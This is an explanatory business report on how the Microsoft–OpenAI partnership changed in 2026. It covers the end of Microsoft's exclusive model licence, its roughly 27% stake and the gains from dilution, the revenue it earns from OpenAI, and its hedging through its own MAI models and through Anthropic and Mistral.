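OpenAI's payments stay at 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The companies did not publish the cap. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, a term Farhadi finds meaningless. The announcement did not mention Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, that access could end early if the experts verified AGI.

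Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032, so its access is as secure as before. But it lost an advantage over other cloud companies, because their customers no longer need Azure to get those models. The loss was smaller than it sounds because OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

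The change also weakens one argument for the MAI models. Microsoft no longer has to share revenue with OpenAI, so it makes more profit from selling OpenAI's models and saves less money by using its own.

Malik (2026) reported on 28 July, in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, that the companies had revised their partnership again and that Microsoft had lost its exclusive rights. The April terms had already ended those rights, so this was probably a late report of the same agreement.

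### Microsoft's stake and its income from OpenAI

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI on 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), the same share as after the October deal. No later percentage seems to be public. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June, according to company filings reported in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026).

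Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can make its profits look better or worse than the results of its own business. Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains from OpenAI in the nine months to March, mostly because other investors' money had diluted its holding. Dilution can produce a gain because existing investors end up with a smaller share of a company that has more assets. If Microsoft owned 40% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, its share would be $4 billion. If new investors then put in $10 billion for a fifth of the company, Microsoft would own 32% of $20 billion, or $6.4 billion. These gains are irregular. In the quarter to 30 September, the net gain was only $207 million, after a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

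OpenAI matters more to Microsoft as a customer. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments. In August, both 陆 and Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, covered estimates that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

The 70% figure is rough. Nadella had said that AI revenue was running at more than $37 billion a year, and 陆 used its growth rate to estimate about $34 billion for the whole financial year. Microsoft also may not count OpenAI's revenue-share payments as part of its AI business, in which case the true proportion is lower. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, wanted a breakdown of the $24.1 billion because he would think better of Microsoft's AI business if most of it was for services.

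Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in the next quarter, to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. It had averaged about $6 billion a quarter in the previous financial year.

### What has changed since March

| Measure | Around March 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own general language models | MAI-1-preview | MAI-Thinking-1, with MAI-Base-2 as the next base model |
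| Licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Revenue from OpenAI | About $6 billion a quarter (average to June) | $10 billion a quarter |
| Stake in OpenAI | About 27% | No newer figure |

Microsoft now needs OpenAI's models less than it did in March, because it has a reasoning model and several coding models of its own, but it depends more on OpenAI's spending. The Superintelligence team can do little about that, since most of the money comes from the computing OpenAI buys and from Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales. A better MAI model could replace GPT in Copilot, but it would not make up for the revenue Azure gets from OpenAI.

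Microsoft has also protected itself by using Anthropic's models and buying shares in Anthropic. That investment gained $3.2 billion in the quarter to June, according to 陆. Microsoft has also invested in the French developer Mistral. Some of the work it moves away from OpenAI may therefore go to another outside supplier rather than to Farhadi's team.
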